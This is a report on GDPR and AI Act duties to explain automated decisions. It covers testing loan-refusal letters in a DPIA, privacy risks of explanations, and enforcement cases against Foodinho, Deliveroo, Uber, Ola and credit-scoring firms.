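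**Contesting.** The 24 people who noticed the error write objections in their own words, and complaints staff receive them among ordinary complaints. The staff reverse only 14 refusals. In the other ten cases, they rerun the model with the same wrong debt figure and confirm the refusal. Veale and colleagues warned that a review without meaningful human input leaves the second decision as open to challenge as the first.

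The lender changes its procedure so that nobody can close a case without checking the disputed figure. When it repeats the exercise, staff correct 23 of the 24 errors, which is still a failure under the lender's own rule. In the remaining case, the objection said only that the decision "can't be right", and a member of staff filed it as a general complaint.

These results allow a rough estimate of the remaining risk. If 2% of the 20,000 refusals a year rest on wrong data, 400 people are affected. With the short letter, about 53 of them would notice the error. With the revised letter and the new procedure, about 307 would get their loan and 93 would not. In practice more than 93 would miss out, since few people study a refusal as closely as paid volunteers do. The lender could probably help more of the 400 by showing every applicant the recorded figures before the decision and asking her to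 confirm them. The test is worth running partly because it shows that the explanation may not be the best remedy.

### What an explanation can leak

The most likely leak requires no technical skill. The revised letter lists the recipient's income and debts, so a partner who opens it, or a stranger who has taken over their email account, learns more than they would from the short letter. The lender can put the details behind a login and offer to send them by post.

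Explanations can also reveal other people's data. The team had planned to add a sentence about a real customer with similar finances whom the lender had approved. In 9 of the 400 letters, the details in that sentence fitted only one person, whom a neighbour or colleague might recognise. The test allowed no such cases, so the team dropped the sentence. Describing a hypothetical change to the applicant's own data instead avoids the problem.

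A subtler attack tries to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train the model. Models tend to fit their training records more closely than other records, and an explanation can show how the model behaves around one record. An attacker who already has someone's data can request an explanation and look for signs of a close fit. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in 2021 that this can work with feature attributions computed from the inner workings of a neural network. If a lender had trained its model only on borrowers who fell behind on payments, a successful attack would reveal that the person was one of them.

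The invented lender's staff set its formula by hand, so the formula has no training data to expose. If the lender switched to several hundred decision trees, the team could take 1,000 records, half of them from the training data, and count how often an attacker correctly guesses whether a record came from that data. Random guessing would get about 500 right and rarely more than 530, so 530 is a sensible limit and a result of 518 would pass. But a passing total can hide a few people with unusual data whom the attacker identifies almost every time, so the team should check their records separately.

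The model itself can leak, too. Suppose the letter tells the applicant one sufficient change for each input: an income of €2,200, a debt of €4,000 or four years in the job. Each change puts her exactly on the threshold, T. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the unknown weights of income, debt and years, then

2,200a + 6,000b + 2c = T

1,800a + 4,000b + 2c = T

1,800a + 6,000b + 4c = T

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *b* = −*a*/5, and subtracting the third from the first gives *c* = 200*a*. The first line then becomes 1,400*a* = *T*. If the threshold is 14 points, *a* is 1/100, *b* is −1/500 and *c* is 2. Anyone who knows that the lender adds up weighted inputs can therefore work out its complete formula from a single letter.

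Copying a complicated model takes many more queries, but Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien Gambs showed in 2020 that attackers can use counterfactuals to build accurate copies of these models too. The risk is greatest with an interactive tool that lets people try different data, so a lender can limit the number of tries per application.

A DPIA assesses risks to people, and losing a trade secret is a commercial loss to the lender. The lender therefore can't use the leak found in the DPIA as a reason to cut two of the three changes from the letter. If it considers the formula secret, it has to use the procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. It might also consider how much a formula with three inputs is worth.

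### The decision at the end of the DPIA

At the end of the EDPB's form, the controller decides whether to abandon the processing, consult the authority, approve the processing, or approve it with conditions. The hypothetical lender would probably approve it on the condition that a second employee checks every rejected objection for the first six months.

The lender could also defend consulting the authority. It rates risks on the form by likelihood and severity, and according to the form, a very severe risk may be unacceptable however rarely it occurs. Most people can cope with being wrongly refused a €5,000 loan, but some of the 93 may need the money for a rental deposit, and the lender doesn't know which. Its severity rating therefore depends on which applicants it considers.

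### How organisations carry out DPIAs

Few organisations are likely to test this thoroughly. Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed people who work on DPIAs in March 2025 and received 29 usable answers:

- 45% worked in teams of two to four people.
- 17% included a representative of the data subjects.
- 55% reviewed their DPIAs at least once a year, and 7% never did.
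- 59% named a change to the process as a reason for a review.
- 7% published their results, and 41% shared them with outside parties on request.

The 17% is the most important figure for codesign, but it amounts to five respondents, and the survey did not ask how much influence the representatives had. It also doesn't show that the other respondents ignored Article 35(9), since many may have asked for people's views without including them in the team.

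Hansen and colleagues recruited their small sample through professional networks, so the respondents probably care more about data protection than most of their colleagues elsewhere, and practice in general may well be worse. On a strict reading of the review duty, the 41% who did not name a change to the process would be breaking the law, though Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that not every such change affects the risk.

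A lender that buys scores without knowing how the agency calculates them can't describe its own decisions properly, and it will struggle to run the first of the four tests. In the survey, 86% of respondents asked outside processors for information, but only 38% involved third parties in describing the processing. Respondents most often named complexity (79%) and lack of time (59%) as major challenges.

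Only one respondent rated their organisation's DPIAs as poor, and most called them good or very good, but this is weak evidence because people were grading their own work. The DPIA itself has the same problem, since the invented lender drew the sample of letters, set the pass marks, chose the volunteers and decided what counted as a high risk. Article 35 does not require it to run any of these tests, and a lender could write only "we send applicants a clear letter" in the box for measures.

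Veale and colleagues observe that even an honest controller may not know about biases in its data, and that subtle ones won't be obvious from a form. They suggest a shared database in which organisations and researchers record the problems they have found in particular kinds of data. That would need more openness than the survey found. The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish impact assessments, although the Working Party recommended publishing at least a summary. A supervisory authority can demand the whole document, but a refused applicant normally can't, so she can't find out whether the lender tested the letter it sent her.

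### National lists and a common template

Each supervisory authority must publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA, and the lists vary widely. In *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues compared the lists of all 27 EU member states and three other European countries. Including the conditions that apply everywhere, Poland's list has 31 conditions, France's and Greece's have 30 each, and Malta's and Sweden's have 15 each. Six countries list creditworthiness assessment, and five (Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany and Greece) list the use of AI.

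The differences between national lists hardly matter for automated loan refusals, because Article 35 itself covers them in every country. They matter more in borderline cases. For example, a company that uses a credit score only to decide which advertisements someone sees might need a DPIA in one country, while a neighbouring country's list doesn't mention that use.

EU legislators want to replace the national lists. Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, the EDPB would draft a list of processing that needs a DPIA, a list of processing that doesn't, and a common template and method, which the Commission would then adopt. The May draft from the Council of the EU gives the EDPB the final say on both lists and lets the Commission adopt only the template. The EDPB would have to finish its work within nine months of the date the new regulation applies, and review it at least every three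 years. The national lists would stay valid until the new ones replace them.

The draft would not change the four required contents of an impact assessment or the duty to seek people's views. It would extend data protection by design to processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf. A firm that runs scoring software for a bank would have to build in safeguards itself, which might help the bank get the records it needs for explanations. The member states have since settled their position, and the details may have changed.

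The EDPB announced its template in April, without waiting for the new law, in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) and invited comments until 9 June. It expects every authority to adopt the template afterwards, either as its only standard or as a model for the national one. Organisations don't have to use it, according to CADE's *The European Data Protection Board introduces template to guide data protection impact assessments* (2026). The academic research group d.pia.lab welcomed it as a step towards more consistent practice in *dpialab contributes to EDPB public consultation on the DPIA template and explainer* (2026).

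A common form would make it easier to compare lenders, but it wouldn't make them test anything. The controller ticks whether each measure is planned, partly implemented or implemented. A column beside the tick boxes is for discussing effectiveness, and the result of 23 corrected errors out of 24 would go there. The EDPB could easily improve the form by asking for the test, the pass mark and the date the controller set that mark.

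### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a second assessment from some organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. As under Article 86, the duty falls on the bank that uses the system and probably doesn't cover a hand-set formula like the invented lender's. The duty starts in December 2027, with the other postponed high-risk rules.

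Before first using the system, the bank must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will do so
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

If a DPIA already covers some of this, the new assessment only has to complement it. The overlap is large. Rintamäki and colleagues found that 23 of the 25 high-risk uses listed in the AI Act clearly involve personal data. Hansen and colleagues mention a tool that reuses DPIA results for the new assessment.

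The two assessments have different strengths when applied to explanations. Article 27 explicitly covers affected groups and complaint arrangements, so it fits Kaminski and Malgieri's middle layer and the lender's third test better than anything in Article 35 does. But its binding text has no counterpart to Article 35(9), and only a recital suggests involving representatives of the people affected. A bank that completed the AI Act's assessment first and copied the answers into its DPIA could easily forget to consult them.

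The AI Act requires more outside scrutiny, because the bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. For banks, this authority will usually be the financial supervisor, whose staff know credit models well but have less experience judging whether a letter lets someone contest a refusal.

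## Delivery riders, drivers and credit-card applicants: how the duties have been enforced

In June and July 2019, Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, inspected the Italian subsidiaries of the food-delivery companies Deliveroo and Glovo on its own initiative. Both subsidiaries used software to decide which riders could choose their working hours first, and neither had carried out a DPIA.

### Foodinho's excellence score

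Glovo's subsidiary, Foodinho, had 18,684 registered riders. According to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), the company's software gave each of them an "excellence score" out of 100, mostly from their last 50 orders:

- 35 points for delivering at times of high demand
- 35 points for efficiency, such as accepting orders within 30 seconds and checking in on time
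- 15 points for customers' ratings
- 10 points for the number of orders delivered
- 5 points for ratings from restaurants and shops

Riders with higher scores saw the weekly calendar of delivery slots before the others. Foodinho kept some slots open to everyone, but didn't tell the Garante how many. A second algorithm, called Jarvis, then assigned the orders within each slot.

According to a document from the parent company, a rider's high-demand score was the number of high-demand orders they delivered in the past 28 days divided by 60, up to a maximum of 1. A rider with 30 of these orders would get half of the 35 points, and 12 more orders would add 7 points. But if a rider chose fewer than five high-demand slots in seven days, those slots did not count. A rider who couldn't work at busy times might therefore have perfect ratings but never get more than 65 points.

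This would have been easy to explain, since the software applied the same fixed weights to everyone. Foodinho told the inspectors that riders could see their score and its components, but the privacy notice in use at the time mentioned neither the score nor any automated decisions. In a later version, Foodinho claimed that it made no automated decisions and created no profiles. It also said that it had told riders about the ratings in interviews and training sessions, but its only evidence was an undated timetable with entries such as "Welcome Glovo".

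A design team should therefore keep a dated copy of everything it tells people. It should also explain what a score leads to, because Article 13 covers the consequences of automated decisions as well as their logic. A rider who sees only a score of 61 out of 100 doesn't know what score would have opened the calendar earlier.

Foodinho had not done a DPIA and had given little thought to the risks. It sent the Garante a preliminary assessment that omitted the profiling. It had written only "N/A" in the section on measures to reduce risk, and had named the British regulator as the authority to consult. Foodinho argued that it needed no DPIA because apps and location tracking were not new technology, although it described its delivery business as innovative in the same submission. The Garante held that profiling and tracking so many workers clearly created a high risk, and that Foodinho had to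 assess the risk before it started. A proper description of the processing would have had to include the score, and whoever wrote it might have noticed that the privacy notice wrongly said there was no score.

Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* lists breaches of Article 13 on information, Article 22(3) on safeguards, Article 25 on data protection by design and Article 35 on DPIAs, as well as of the rules on storage periods, security, records and the monitoring of workers. Foodinho said riders could contest a score through its chat, email address and help desks, but the Garante found no evidence that the company had set these up for that purpose or that riders knew they had the right to contest a score.

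The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It gave the company 60 days to correct its notice, write a DPIA and create a real way to obtain human intervention and contest decisions. Foodinho had to start checking its algorithms regularly for errors and prevent discriminatory use of ratings. It has to repeat the check on ratings whenever it changes how they affect the score.

### Deliveroo's booking times

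Deliveroo Italy had about 8,000 riders, who booked their sessions for the following week on Mondays. Some could book at 11:00, others at 15:00 and the rest at 17:00, according to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). The software assigned these times using two figures from the previous 14 days: the share of booked sessions in which the rider had come online, and the number of sessions worked between 19:00 and 21:00 from Friday to Sunday.

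Deliveroo's riders could see both figures in the app, and each Sunday they received a notification of their booking time. This was close to a useful explanation, and better than anything Foodinho could prove it had given. But the privacy notice mentioned profiling and priority booking without meaningful information about the logic, so the Garante found a breach of Article 13. The figures were also of limited use without the thresholds, because a rider who had attended 80% of sessions couldn't tell whether 85% would have meant booking at 11:00.

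Deliveroo argued that priority booking caused riders only minor inconvenience. The Garante disagreed, because riders who booked early left fewer sessions, and so less work, for everyone else.

Deliveroo abandoned priority booking in November 2020, eight months before the decision. The Garante gave the company credit for this but pointed out that it had not explained how its other algorithm, Frank, now chose a rider for each order. Frank had to use some criteria unless it assigned orders at random. Deliveroo had to give riders precise information about the current system and about what it did with the statistics it had already collected. A company therefore needs to update its explanation whenever it changes the system, even if the change is an improvement.

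The Garante found that Deliveroo had breached the same articles as Foodinho and fined it €2.5 million, which the company could settle by paying half before the appeal deadline. Deliveroo also had to write a DPIA, which it had judged unnecessary in an undated, unsigned document with little reasoning.

### A second fine for Foodinho

Garante Privacy investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a crash and the company disconnected his account, and then issued its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that the company must rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account and have properly trained staff check the algorithms' decisions.

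A deactivation message may be the only explanation a rider gets, though few design teams would think of it as one. The same standard text goes to everyone in a category, including a rider who is in hospital or has died. Staff could test the message against the worst case they can imagine with almost no effort.

The second order also raises doubts about whether the first worked. The Garante told Foodinho in 2021 to arrange human intervention within 60 days, but more than three years later it was still ordering the company to have people check the software's decisions.

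### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Drivers who had worked through the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola brought the Dutch cases themselves. Several belonged to the ADCU, a British drivers' union. The drivers asked the companies for their personal data and an explanation of automated decisions, and went to court in Amsterdam when the answers did not satisfy them.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court found that Ola deducted money from drivers automatically, and ordered the company to tell them the main criteria and their role in the deductions. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) described this as the first time a court had recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. However, the court accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed the decisions to remove drivers for alleged fraud, so Article 22 did not apply to those decisions.

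The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different result in three rulings on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, one concerned how Uber pairs drivers with passengers, sets fares in advance and calculates average ratings, and another concerned Ola's fraud probability score, its "earning profile" of each driver and how it allocates journeys. The court treated such systems as automated decisions that significantly affect drivers, because they influence their earnings. Explaining these decisions means disclosing the factors and how much each one counts.

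The ruling on deactivated accounts matters most for human review. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud and ended their access to work, and WageIndicator notes that it had no personal contact with them. Uber again relied on its specialist team, but the Court of Appeal considered the team's involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had or what they had assessed.

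BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement should include. For designers, this means a reviewer needs the relevant knowledge, the authority to overturn the software and access to the person's account of events, none of which a "confirm" button beside the software's recommendation would provide. The system should also record what the reviewer looked at, since a company that can't prove the review took place will probably have to defend the decision as an automated one.

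Uber's trade-secret defence also failed. The court held that companies cannot use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Court of Justice's later procedure for trade secrets is slightly more favourable to companies.

Uber did not comply with the April ruling. In October 2023, in a case about two drivers from Portugal and the United Kingdom, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, equal to 146 days at €4,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The €584,000 comes to €292,000 per driver, compared with about €139 per registered rider for Foodinho's 2021 fine. Unlike a single fine, daily penalties put pressure on a company to produce the explanation.

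### Unexplained credit refusals

The Hamburg authority's case is closest to that of the bank and its loan applicant. The authority announced a €492,000 fine on a financial company on 30 September 2025, in an interim report on its fines for the year, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025). The company's software had refused credit-card applications without human involvement. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* adds that the software had wrongly refused people with good credit scores. When applicants asked why, the company sent them standard text instead of meaningful information, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports.

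The tracker doesn't list the company's name or the articles it infringed. The conduct suggests breaches of Article 15 and the safeguards in Article 22, but the authority may have relied on other articles. German authorities rarely publish the full text of a fine notice, so other lenders can't compare their letters with the ones that failed. They can still learn that an explanation has to use the applicant's data. A lender could test its letters by swapping those of two refused applicants, and if neither would notice, the letters are too general.

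Berlin's authority had dealt with a similar case in 2023. *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a notice from Moldova's National Centre for Personal Data Protection, describes a €300,000 fine on a bank for a lack of transparency about its automated refusal of a credit card.

The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically rejected a consumer because of a risk assessment from the credit agency KSV1870. The privacy group noyb complained on the consumer's behalf in August 2024. In September 2025, Austria's supervisory authority held that KSV1870's calculation and transmission of the score was a prohibited automated decision, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The authority restricted the processing immediately and ordered both companies to disclose information.

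The case extends the Court of Justice's reasoning in SCHUFA from credit applicants to someone seeking an electricity contract. A supplier that buys scores should specify in its contract with the scoring agency which company explains what to the customer. Otherwise, each may refer the customer to the other.

### How the companies defended themselves

| Defence | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People set the parameters, so the software did not decide alone | Foodinho | The Garante rejected this, because the software still produced the scores |
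| Riders' contracts made automated decisions necessary | Foodinho | The Garante accepted this, but the company lacked the required safeguards |
| The parent company was responsible for the system or its risks | Foodinho and Deliveroo | The Garante held each subsidiary responsible as a controller |
| Trained staff reviewed the decisions | Uber | The District Court agreed in 2021, and the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023 |
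| An explanation would reveal trade secrets | Uber | The Court of Appeal rejected this |
| The fine exceeded the legal maximum | Foodinho | A Milan court agreed in 2022, and Italy's highest court disagreed in 2023 |

The Garante did not tell either company to stop ranking riders by software, so a company that explains its scores and offers a proper review can continue. The defence that the parent company controls the algorithm also has some merit in practice, because a subsidiary may not know how the algorithm works. Foodinho could set some parameters but could not change the algorithm that assigned orders. But riders should not be worse off because a group has split itself into several companies, and the subsidiary can demand the information before it starts using the system.

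Foodinho's greatest success was getting its 2021 fine annulled, on grounds unrelated to explanations. The Milan court calculated that the fine was 7.29% of the company's annual turnover, which implies a turnover of roughly €36 million. It thought that the GDPR capped the fine at 4%, or about €1.4 million. The judges annulled the fine because they believed they had no power to reduce it.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, overturned that judgment in September 2023. The GDPR's upper limit for serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of turnover, *whichever is higher*. Resta (2023) explains in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* that the percentage therefore matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Court of Cassation also held that judges can change the amount of a fine, and sent the case back to Milan.

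Foodinho may still have had a point about proportionality. Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise* reports that the Milan court noted that the Garante's fines averaged only 0.0019% of turnover. That average is weaker evidence of a disproportionate fine than it seems, since the same sum is a tiny share of a huge company's turnover and a large share of a small one's. More than four years after the inspection, the size of the fine was still undecided.

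### Why there are so few cases

The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists 3,059 fines, and only a very small share appear to be for unexplained automated decisions. This is partly because a company can often avoid Article 22 by adding an employee to the process. The Uber ruling makes this harder, but only when people get far enough to challenge the employee's role.

Most people never reach that point, because they don't know that software made the decision. Foodinho told its riders in a notice that it didn't make automated decisions. A rider who finds no free slots in the calendar on Friday evening might assume that Friday evenings are popular. Articles 13 and 14 should prevent this, but people who receive a false notice have no way of knowing it is false.

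Someone who knows must also have a reason to ask. The applicants in the Hamburg case had good credit, so they had reason to suspect a mistake. An applicant with average finances is more likely to accept the refusal, even if a wrong debt figure caused it. The cases that reach an authority therefore probably involve the most obvious errors.

Persisting with a claim takes time and usually the help of an organisation. The Uber drivers had support from their union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, but won only in a second court. The Austrian consumer had noyb's help and waited almost 13 months. Without such help, few people would spend a year fighting over a credit card or an electricity contract. Lawyers also have little reason to take these cases, because the client often wins only a letter.

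An authority that investigates on its own initiative avoids all these obstacles. The Garante's inspectors logged in to Foodinho's systems, looked at the scores and took screenshots. They later obtained documents about the algorithm from their Spanish colleagues. Riders could not have gathered this evidence themselves. But the Garante took about two years to reach a decision after each inspection, so authorities can investigate only a few companies this way.

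Companies can easily remove two of the obstacles by stating in the refusal that software made the decision and giving the reasons. People would then not have to suspect that the decision was automated or ask for an explanation. Companies have little incentive to do this voluntarily, since it would bring them more objections. Authorities could make it a standard condition whenever they close a case.

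### What limits on access requests would mean for workers

A November 2026 study by the European Trade Union Institute criticised the Digital Omnibus for weakening employees' data protection. The institute is close to the trade unions, but the Amsterdam cases support its concern. They show how the proposed rule against abusive access requests could affect workers.

Uber argued in 2021 that the drivers were abusing their right of access because they and their union also wanted the data for other disputes. The District Court rejected this argument, but a company that raised it again under the proposed wording would have a better chance. It should still fail against a driver who wants to contest the closure of her account or an applicant who was refused a loan. But a driver who asks how Uber sets fares may want evidence for a pay claim, and an employer could call that an unrelated purpose. The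 two purposes overlap, because a worker can hardly tell whether the software treated her fairly without knowing how it calculates her pay.

The Commission's concern is legitimate, because some people do send access requests mainly to pressure an opponent or obtain a settlement. A narrow rule against this would do workers little harm if the company had to prove the abuse. But even an unjustified refusal would force the worker to complain or sue, and most people give up at that point. Uber's conduct after April 2023 suggests that some companies would take advantage of the resulting delay.

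Platform workers, such as Foodinho's riders and Uber's drivers, should soon be able to rely on another law besides the GDPR. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states have a deadline of 2 December 2026 to implement, gives them a right to have automated decisions explained and reviewed, and requires a human to decide whether to close an account. A warehouse worker or call-centre employee whose shifts depend on a score would still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.
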